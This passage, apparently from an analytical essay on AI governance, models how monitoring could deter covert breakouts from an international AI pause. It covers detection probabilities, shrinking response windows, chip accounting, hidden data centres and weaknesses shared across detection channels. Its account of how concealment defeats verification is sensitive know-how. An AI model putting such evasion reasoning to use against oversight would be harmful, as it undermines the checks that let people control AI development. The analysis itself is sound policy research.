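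The second advantage is that a government can destroy the company. If closure wiped out the whole $1.4 trillion, even a small chance of it would matter more than the fine. The next table assumes that the firm always forfeits the gain when caught, and pays the $2.1 billion fine if the government leaves it open:

| Chance that a detected violation leads to closure | Required detection probability (p*) |
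|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

A one-in-ten chance of closure can deter a firm even when monitoring is very poor. No penalty in Gan's example is nearly as severe, because a state caught breaking out keeps its territory, its army and a chance of winning the restarted race.

Governments can also punish the people who make the decision. Suppose the chief executive owns 1 percent of the firm. The violation would earn the chief executive $140 million and the fine would cost them $21 million, so their p* is 87 percent, the same as the firm's. If detection also led to a prison sentence that the chief executive would pay $1 billion to avoid, their p* would fall to 12 percent. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person knew about the violation, which is harder than proving that the company committed it. A head of government who orders a breakout is unlikely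 to face a domestic court.

Violations by firms are also easier to detect than violations by states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is about verification between states, where the violator can use a government's resources to hide its activity. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods would work for domestic regulation, and they treat domestic violators as less capable adversaries. A government can search a company's offices, question its staff under oath, and request records from its bank, electricity supplier and cloud provider, and the company cannot refuse by claiming sovereignty. Ownership of chips is also fairly easy to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators can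 use ownership data to decide whose records to demand, though the data does not show what the chips are being used for.

Employees may be the best source of information about a firm's violations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. California's law bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If a worker shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. By contrast, a state secretly seeking decisive AI advantage can threaten its own whistleblowers with prison.

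The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds routine checks by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it unredacted versions of the documents they publish. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan, but a law that capped training runs could use the same arrangement.

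Finally, a company would find it hard to outgrow these powers. Its computers stand on land that a government controls, and they run on electricity that the government can cut off. Even a firm far ahead of every competitor would have to resist the police and the army of its own country before it was beyond punishment. A state begins with its own army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, and needs only enough of a lead to neutralise its rivals' forces. The main differences are as follows:

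| | Firm that defies its own government | State that breaks an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Profit, market value and perhaps influence, which the government can partly take back | Possibly lasting control over its rivals, which nobody can take back |
| Loss when caught | Anything from a small fine to closure and prison | A restarted race, lost trade or a damaged project, but the state survives |
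| Certainty of detection | Higher, because officials can search premises, compel records and protect informers | Lower, because inspectors see only what the agreement allows and the state can silence informers |
| Certainty of punishment | Depends on one government and its courts | Depends on a rival that also suffers from the punishment, and sometimes on a coalition |
| Time to respond | Usually longer, because the government remains the stronger party | Ends when the violator gains a decisive advantage |

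The entries for firms assume that the government is competent and wants the rules to work. The entry for the firm's gain also assumes that the company mainly wants money. If its leaders believe that superintelligence would put them beyond the government's reach, their gain resembles a state's. Suppose they value that outcome at 100 times the company's worth. If they are certain of success, the required detection probability, p*, is 99 percent even when detection always leads to closure. If they think they have a 1 percent chance of success, p* is 50 percent, still far above the 1 percent in the commercial case. A government that assumes the most ambitious firms care only about profit could therefore badly underestimate the detection probability needed to deter them.

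### Limited liability and weak enforcement

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, which caps every financial penalty. A start-up worth $2 billion with a plan that would bring in $100 billion has a p* of 98 percent, even if the government is certain to close it once it is caught. A large company near bankruptcy has the same incentive, since its owners have little left to lose. For such firms, Becker's advice to combine heavy fines with rare inspections does not work. The government has to inspect these firms more often, require insurance or a deposit before they may train large models, or rely on criminal penalties for their managers.

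Lawsuits by victims have the same ceiling, and they come only after someone has been hurt, so they would not address a secret training run that had not yet caused harm. New York's law does not let private parties sue over violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would go further by shielding developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

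Enforcement may also be weak. New York forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki. A year of fines would total $365,000, which the firm in the example earns in less than three minutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that Californian agencies still need specialised expertise to evaluate incidents. Officials who cannot tell an ordinary training run from a forbidden one will miss violations, however many records they can demand.

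The whistleblower rules also have gaps. California's new protections apply to employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and amendments removed contractors from coverage. An engineer who runs a forbidden training job might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees.

Governments don't always act quickly either. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours in all three if there is an imminent danger to life. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. These protections are reasonable for a fine, but a secret training run could finish before the process does. A law meant to stop a breakout would need to include a power to suspend work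 before hearing the company's objections.

The most serious weakness is that a government may come to depend on a company too much to punish it, even if the company never becomes able to defeat the government. Closing a firm worth $1.4 trillion would cut off its customers and hurt savers who own its shares, and might disable government offices or military units that use its models. Trump's remark that he would not accept rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value suggests how a president might respond to a proposal to close such a firm. In an inspection game, violations increase when responding to them does more harm to the inspector, and closing an AI company does more harm to everyone else as the company grows.

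In the example, this alone does not destroy deterrence, since a 1 percent chance of closure still lowers p* to 47 percent. But a company that supplies the government can judge that chance better than an outsider can, and may know that it is zero. The government could keep its threat credible by prosecuting managers while leaving the company open, or by replacing its management. It could also buy from several developers so that it could manage without any one of them.

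### When the state backs the firm

A government's powers over a company don't help enforce an AI agreement if the government wants the violation to happen. It might secretly pay a company to carry out a covert project, or learn of one and decide not to look further. In either case, the rival state has to deter the government, and the firm's fear of prosecution no longer matters. The required detection probability is then the one that deters a state, rather than the 1 percent that deters a firm facing certain closure. If full control is worth 20 times survival, that probability is 62 percent in Gan's example, and 86 percent for a government that sees little danger in racing.

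Scher and Thiergart expect the major AI projects of the future to involve states, so this may be the normal case. All three current US state laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. These exemptions have ordinary uses, such as protecting defence work, but they also mean that state officials could do little about a project the federal government wanted.

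Whistleblower protection also fails when the government backs the project. The only authorities covered by California's law are American. A worker could report the project to the attorney general or to a federal office that might be paying for it, but would have no protection under the law for telling an international inspectorate. An AI agreement could require each member to protect disclosures to the inspectorate.

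A government can also use a company to deny responsibility. If inspectors find a forbidden training run, the government can blame a rogue firm, and its rival must decide whether to believe this before restarting a race. The rival can test the claim by asking the government to close the site and admit inspectors within a few days. Suppose the rival initially thinks a rogue firm and a state-backed project are equally likely. It expects a government that had no part in the project to agree 90 percent of the time, and one that backed it to agree 20 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of state backing from 50 to 89 percent, while agreement lowers it to 18 percent. Agreement cannot lower it to zero, because a government with several covert sites might give up one to protect the others.

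The agreement can make denial less useful by holding each government responsible for every large AI project on its territory, whoever owns it. A government that wants to comply then has a strong reason to police its companies, and enough power over them to do so. One that wants to cheat gains little by attributing its project to a company, though it can still hire the company's engineers and use its chips.

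## The time left to respond

A government can punish one of its own companies years after a violation, because the company will probably still be weaker than the state, but it may not have years to respond when another state secretly breaks an AI agreement. The *response window* is the time after a breakout begins when a rival can still respond effectively. A state that expects to be detected only after this window closes has no reason to fear detection.

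The chance of timely detection depends on how fast the covert project moves as well as how good the monitoring is. Suppose inspectors would eventually find any covert project, but take two years on average. If a project needs one year to gain a decisive advantage, inspectors have a 39 percent chance of finding it in time. If it needs four months, their chance is only 15 percent.

### Timeliness in nuclear arms control

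American officials used a similar standard for nuclear treaties. *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller, 2020) credits it to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator under Ronald Reagan. Nitze defined verification as effective if it detects cheating early enough for the other side to act before the cheater gains a strategic advantage.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, reports that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, which might do political damage, and called its standard "effective verification". In practice the two standards were much alike. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the arms treaty of 1979, defines adequacy as a chance of timely discovery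 high enough to deter a significant violation, which describes the required detection probability, p*.

These standards tolerated small violations. New START, which Gottemoeller helped negotiate, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so ten hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. A standard for AI could tolerate much less, because a single hidden project might give a state a decisive advantage.

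The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, puts numbers on timeliness. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it starts from the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary:

| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
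|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same conversion times. It also describes targets that the agency sets for each state separately, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. An AI agreement would also need targets that combine a probability with a deadline, since neither means much without the other.

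The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a state already has hidden chips and a trained team, so the available time starts when forbidden work begins. The agency accepts slower detection in states where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors confident that a country had no hidden chips could likewise accept slower detection there.

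Even the nuclear goals do not always leave time to respond. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the metal parts in ten days, well within the one-month goal, though it would still have to assemble the bomb.

### Detection as a monthly rate

To combine probability and time in one formula, let m be the average number of findings a month while a covert project is running, and let w be the response window in months. If a finding is equally likely at any moment, the chance of getting through the whole window without one is exp(−mw). The chance of timely detection is therefore

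p = 1 − exp(−mw).

Deterrence requires p to be at least p*, so the monitoring rate has to satisfy

m ≥ −ln(1 − p*)/w.

In Gan's example, p* is 32 percent and the window is 12 months, so the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow can still deter the cheating state because a 32 percent chance of a finding within the window is enough to make the gamble unattractive, even though the average finding would come 19 months too late.

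A 90 percent chance of detection within 12 months takes 0.19 findings a month, or one every 5.2 months. Halving the window doubles the required rate, as the next table shows for four of the detection probabilities calculated earlier:

| Required detection probability (p*) | Average time to a finding, 12-month window | 6-month window | 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 31 months | 16 months | 7.8 months |
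| 62% | 12 months | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 86% | 6.1 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 99% | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |

With the basic formula for p*, the required rate equals ln(1 + G/L)/w. Because of the logarithm, the rate rises slowly as the gain grows. If the gain grows from 10 to 100 times the loss, monitoring has to produce findings 1.9 times as often. Halving the response window doubles the required rate, so inspectors should worry about losing half the window at least as much as about a tenfold rise in the gain.

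The constant rate is a simplification. A new project might leave no evidence for its first four months. Monitoring at 0.032 findings a month would then have only eight months of the window left, and the chance of detection would fall from 32 to 23 percent. But a state also has to hide its preparations. If monitoring could detect these at the same rate for a year before the breakout began, the chance of detection would rise to 54 percent.

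### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The response window may get shorter even if both sides comply. Gan calls this the agreement clock. In his main example, a follower is six months behind a leader when both agree to pause for three years. The clock works as follows:

1. The pause freezes the gap between the two countries. If the follower cheats while the leader waits, it begins to close the gap.
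2. The follower's own research closes part of the gap, and copying what the leader already knows closes another 10.6 percent of whatever remains each month. Copying therefore slows down as the follower gets closer, and closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.
3. Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months, which is enough to double the follower's potential research speed every year.
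4. A secret project that starts later faces the same gap with more computing power. The follower needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

A simpler version of the model, with research at a constant speed, explains the 12 months. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. The follower takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times its original lag to catch up. If copying contributes 3.9 times as much as research, this multiple is 2, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

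An outside observer would see no change in the gap between leader and follower during the pause, so the gap is a poor guide to the time left to respond. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is just soon enough if the breakout starts on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

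### What each side will pay for monitoring

Deterrence requires a minimum rate of findings, which rises as the window shrinks. The two countries' willingness to pay for monitoring sets a maximum. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. He assumes that a rate of one finding a month costs each country 27 in the same units, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

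| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of complying after monitoring costs (race = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time shrinks to that length in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

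The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the leader takes to restart after a finding:

| Cost of monitoring | Last month of cooperation, no delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's assumption | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Cannot start | Cannot start | Cannot start |

(In month 31.8, the time left in the three-year pause equals the follower's catch-up time. A later breakout could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.)

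Gan's inputs are illustrative and his monitoring cost looks high, so these dates are not forecasts. At the start of the pause, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring, more than the 0.8 it would spend on an active AI programme. If monitoring cost a tenth as much as an AI programme, the critical window would be less than three weeks, and cost would hardly limit the agreement. The assumption of a constant price per finding is also doubtful, since the first satellites and inspectors probably reveal more than later ones.

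But monitoring has drawbacks besides its financial cost. Gottemoeller recalls that nuclear bases essentially had to shut down during inspections, sometimes for days, and that long visits could expose secrets. Partly for these reasons, the United States wanted fewer inspections under New START, which replaced 12 types of inspection with two. The United States also gave up continuous monitoring of a Russian missile factory, an expensive programme that had run for almost 20 years without finding banned missiles. A data centre with millions of customers could not easily stop work for inspectors. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk of letting a rival look inside.

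A government that has little fear of a race is harder to deter and less willing to pay for deterrence. With the three catastrophe risks at a quarter of their original values and full control worth 20 times survival, the required detection probability, p*, is 86 percent and the critical window is 37 months, which is longer than the whole pause. Such an agreement could start only if monitoring cost about two thirds less.

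Too much fear of a race can also make the agreement fail. When Gan replaces the risks he chose with those from his own simulation, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement becomes workable in month 6.1. It stops working in month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

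### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with more computing power of its own does not. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the assumed cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

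Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. This is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so on these numbers an agreement could not start. A covert project would presumably be slower than a company working in the open, which might raise the catch-up time above the critical window.

If the two countries are exactly equal, a cheating state is ahead from the first day, and no amount of monitoring could find it before then. An agreement is possible only if a slight lead is not decisive. Suppose a state needs to advance as far as it would in the first 12 months of an unrestricted race. If it starts cheating d months into the pause, growth in computing power shortens the time it needs to

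12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. The next table compares such cases:

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | After two years (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on copying | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing | 4.4 | 1.2 | Cannot start |
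| Equals, 6 months of progress is decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | Cannot start |
| Equals, 9 months of progress is decisive | 9.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Equals, 12 months of progress is decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Equals, 18 months of progress is decisive | 18.0 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

Export controls that keep a follower short of chips can therefore make an agreement easier to monitor. They also give the follower less reason to sign, as unequal agreements generally do. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month of cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

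### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At the 32 percent threshold, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. To keep the chance of success down to some level β, monitoring needs a rate of at least ln(1/β)/w, whatever the cheating state's payoffs are. For a 12-month window and Gan's monitoring cost, this gives:

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings needed a month | Cost to each country |
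|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 10.4 |

Neither country would pay for more monitoring than the second row lists. At that level, monitoring costs each country as much as it gains from the agreement, and a breakout on the first day still has about an even chance of succeeding. The countries could afford to prevent nine breakouts in ten only if monitoring cost about 70 percent less.

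The danger to a complying state is the chance that its rival tries a breakout multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival tries anyway, monitoring at the threshold leaves a 6.8 percent chance of a successful breakout. A country might accept that risk in a treaty on nuclear tests, where a missed violation would rarely be decisive. With AI, it might never get the chance to recover from missing one, so it has good reason to want more monitoring than deterrence requires and to look for cheaper ways to provide it.

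### Whether being overtaken is decisive

Gan assumes the response window closes once the follower passes the leader's frozen systems. But in his example, the leader can restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. If only that milestone is decisive, the breakout fails even if it is never detected.

A follower that cheated from the first day would have the most capable AI for at least two years, from month 12 until the leader restarts in month 36. It might use that time to attack the leader's data centres or develop weapons. If it needed to be ahead for six months before it could use its lead decisively, the response window would be 18 months at the start and 11.7 months after two years, still far above the critical 6.89 months. Cooperation would remain workable well past month 18.9.

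The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. A country can build a very effective cyberweapon without having the best AI overall. If the follower could gain a decisive advantage three months before catching up, this would have the same effect as a three-month delay in responding, and cooperation would end around month 7.

A leader that cheats does not need to overtake anyone, because it is already ahead. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond throughout the pause. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4. An agreement between the United States and China has to deter both countries, so its inspectors would have to plan for the shorter of the two response times.

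### Lengthening the window

The time left to respond shrinks as computing power grows, so slower growth leaves more time. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the last month of cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If it stopped growing altogether, the response window would stop shrinking, but both countries would have to give up new chips for ordinary uses as well as for research. That is a much larger sacrifice than pausing the most advanced work. The total length of an unrestricted race matters far less. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the last month of cooperation only from 18.9 to 19.1.

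A leader can also make its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens that time to 13.5 months. But better secrecy may make inspections harder. New START offers a partial model. Gottemoeller describes how its inspectors counted the objects on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. Inspectors of AI projects would similarly need to confirm how a country was using its chips without learning how its models worked.

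During the first two years of the pause, the window shrinks by about a quarter of a month every month, so a one-month delay in responding ends cooperation about four months sooner. Restarting research is only part of the delay. As Woolf explains, analysts first have to interpret the data, and political leaders then decide whether it shows a violation and what to do about it. To shorten this delay, an agreement could set deadlines for inspecting suspicious sites, and each government could prepare a restart plan in advance. Skipping the inspection would also save time, but it would cause more false alarms.

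Verified safety research makes complying with an agreement more valuable, so deterrence takes less monitoring, and each country is willing to pay for more of it. This lengthens the agreement's useful life without changing the follower's catch-up time. Gan estimates that it shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

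Finally, negotiators could write the agreement so that its standards tighten over time. By month 24, deterrence requires about twice as many findings a month as on the first day, so they could schedule more inspections in advance or set an earlier end to the pause. On Gan's main assumptions, cooperation would stop being workable less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause, and a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or a near halt in the growth of computing power.

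## The detection probability that verification could reach

A government that sees AI as decisive might comply only if it expects a 60 to 95 percent chance of being caught in time. No two states have inspected each other's AI work, so nobody has measured how likely monitoring would be to catch a violation. Any estimate must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of how well outsiders can find data centres, records of where chips went, and the history of other secret programmes.

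### Where evidence could come from

Inspectors have to watch the data centres they know about and search for chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and three of them rely on much the same evidence: those by Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, and Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025). All three teams would track chips from the factory, keep a registry of their locations, post inspectors at known data centres and let them visit suspicious sites. They would also use satellites, protect whistleblowers and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart include both electricity monitoring and signals intelligence, while the other two teams each include only one of these.

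| Channel | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that are missing from the records | Poor records of chips sold before the agreement |
| Data-centre inspection | Forbidden work on known chips | Cannot find unknown sites |
| Satellite images | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity data | Large, constant loads | Utilities must cooperate, and some factories have similar loads |
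| Intelligence | Orders, plans and messages | Governments may not want to reveal their sources |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | A state can threaten or isolate its staff |

Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already control the chips they know about. If inspectors could not tell what a declared data centre was doing, they could insist on switching it off. Hidden chips are the harder problem, and the eight proposals cover them less.

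### Finding a hidden data centre

The usual unit for the size of a data centre is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Smaller sites are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

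The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample was limited, the classifier could still miss some large sites elsewhere. Finding 30 out of 30, for example, would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public classifier, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that nobody can tell from public information how much better.

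Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A larger project would probably have to use several sites, which would give inspectors more chances to find it. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding each of five large sites, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. The result is the same for fifty smaller sites if they have a 5 percent chance of finding each. Both calculations require the chances to be independent, which is doubtful if the same people hide all the sites.

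Searching for smaller sites also produces more false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A search that wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate data centres would produce at most 13 false leads in the first group and 300 in the second. Inspectors could visit 13 sites quickly, but 300 visits might take longer than the response window allows.

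### Counting the chips

Inspectors could also start from the number of chips factories have made and try to account for each one. Using public records, Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to their owners, but the data centres it has identified house only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to still leave about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for.

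Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues present in *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation rather than a prediction, assumes that governments could do much better. They estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most of these chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the others through sales records. Some of the monitoring equipment for these data centres doesn't exist yet, but Alexander says it could be ready in one or two years.

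Locating 98.5 percent of chips would still leave room for a covert project. In the version of the scenario in which China cheats, its project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The missing 1.5 percent would come to 3 million, six times the size of the project. Missing chips might be broken, lost or badly recorded, so a gap in the accounts could justify further investigation but would not prove that anyone had cheated.

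The assumed size of the secret project is uncertain. The Plan A team estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, or roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, if it began a year before the deal. This 80 percent range covers only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A central estimate of 1.5 million is three times the scenario's figure, though it doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project.

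Chip smuggling under American export controls is a real-world test of chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, or about 45 percent of the median. Smugglers may already have moved more computing power than Plan A's covert project would use, and more than half of it may have left no public trace.

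Joint monitoring should do better, because inspectors would track new chips from the factory and both governments would have to open their data centres. But it would start with incomplete records, and a state that expected an agreement could buy chips before counting began.

Monitoring declared chips may be fairly cheap. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of relevant computing is in large data centres that states could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Compared with these figures, Gan's example, in which monitoring costs each country more than an AI programme, looks far too pessimistic. However, the lower figures exclude the cost of searching for hidden chips, which probably has no natural upper limit.

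### Combining channels and years

A covert project stays hidden only if every channel misses it. If the channels are independent, the combined chance of detection is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances for each channel. Suppose that over the life of a project, chip accounting has a 30 percent chance of finding it, inspections 20 percent, satellites and electricity data together 40 percent, intelligence 40 percent and whistleblowers 30 percent. The chance that they all miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 14 percent, so the combined chance of detection is 86 percent. None of these channels could deter a determined state alone, but together they reach the figure calculated earlier for a government that sees a large prize and little danger.

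Detection channels are rarely independent. Satellites and electricity data both work less well on small sites. Sales records and ownership databases share any gaps that date from before the agreement. Strict security makes spies harder to recruit and violations harder for employees to report.

These shared blind spots can greatly lower the combined detection probability. Suppose half of all covert projects are well hidden and half are badly hidden. Each of four channels finds 10 percent of the first kind and 70 percent of the second, so each has an average success rate of 40 percent. An analyst who assumed the channels were independent would calculate a combined detection probability of 87 percent. The true average is 67 percent, and for well-hidden projects it is only 34 percent. A fifth channel with the same blind spots would raise the true average by less than 4 percentage points. A state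 planning a breakout would try to hide its project well, so deterrence depends on the 34 percent figure.

Inspectors should therefore prefer a new channel that finds projects the others miss, even if it has a lower success rate. Adding a channel with a 30 percent chance of finding a well-hidden project would raise the probability of detecting one from 34 to 54 percent.

Time works in the same way. If monitoring has a 20 percent chance of finding a project each year, it has a 67 percent chance over five years and an 89 percent chance over ten. The next table reverses the calculation, showing the annual chance that monitoring needs for some of the required detection probabilities found earlier:

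| Required detection probability (p*) | One-year response window | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 32% | 7% | 4% |
| 62% | 62% | 18% | 9% |
| 86% | 86% | 33% | 18% |
| 95% | 95% | 45% | 26% |

Monitoring that would be far too weak against a one-year project could deter a ten-year one.

The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because a project that goes undetected for a year is probably one of the better hidden ones. If half of projects face a 30 percent annual chance of detection and half face 10 percent, the average chance is 20 percent in the first year, but inspectors would find only 62 percent of projects within five years and 81 percent within ten.

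### How long secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

The history of nuclear and biological weapons programmes gives a rough idea of what annual chance of detection is realistic. The dates below are approximate because governments often suspected a programme before they could prove it existed.

| Programme | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's uranium enrichment | 17 years (1985–2002) | An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz |
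| Soviet biological weapons, after a treaty banned them | 14 years (1975–1989) | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 9 years (1982–1991) | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | 6 years (2001–2007) | Photographs obtained by intelligence services |

The four programmes stayed hidden for a total of 46 years, an average of one exposure every 11.5 years. At that rate, the chance of detection is about 8 percent in one year, 35 percent over five years and 58 percent over ten. For a state with a p* of 62 percent, that is almost enough to deter a ten-year project but far too little to deter a one-year project.

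Four famous cases are a biased sample. They leave out programmes that nobody ever found, which raises the 8 percent estimate, but they were also chosen for having lasted long enough to become famous, which lowers it. The monitoring in these cases was also much weaker than AI researchers propose. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In Iraq, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the country's main nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on the secret programme, partly at the same complex. They missed it because the rules limited them to what Iraq had declared.

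Iran's programme also shows that larger projects are harder to hide. Its early research stayed secret for well over a decade, but the large plant at Natanz became public about two years after construction began. An AI project with hundreds of thousands of chips would be more like the plant than the early research, unless better algorithms let it use fewer chips.

The Soviet case gives little reason to rely on whistleblowers to expose a covert AI project. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Assuming 30,000 staff, they had worked a total of 420,000 person-years before the defection of 1989. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have only about a 1 percent chance of being exposed in ten years. If each of those 500 people instead had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the project in any year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39 percent in one year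 and 92 percent in five. The rate for knowledgeable staff elsewhere would be higher than the Soviet rate, because many of the Soviet staff didn't know what their work was for and few could leave the country. It would still depend on how much the state could frighten or isolate them.

Clues can also fail to settle whether a state is running a secret programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Even the programme's most visible accident would not have given another state enough evidence to respond within a year.

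### What Plan A's 10 percent means

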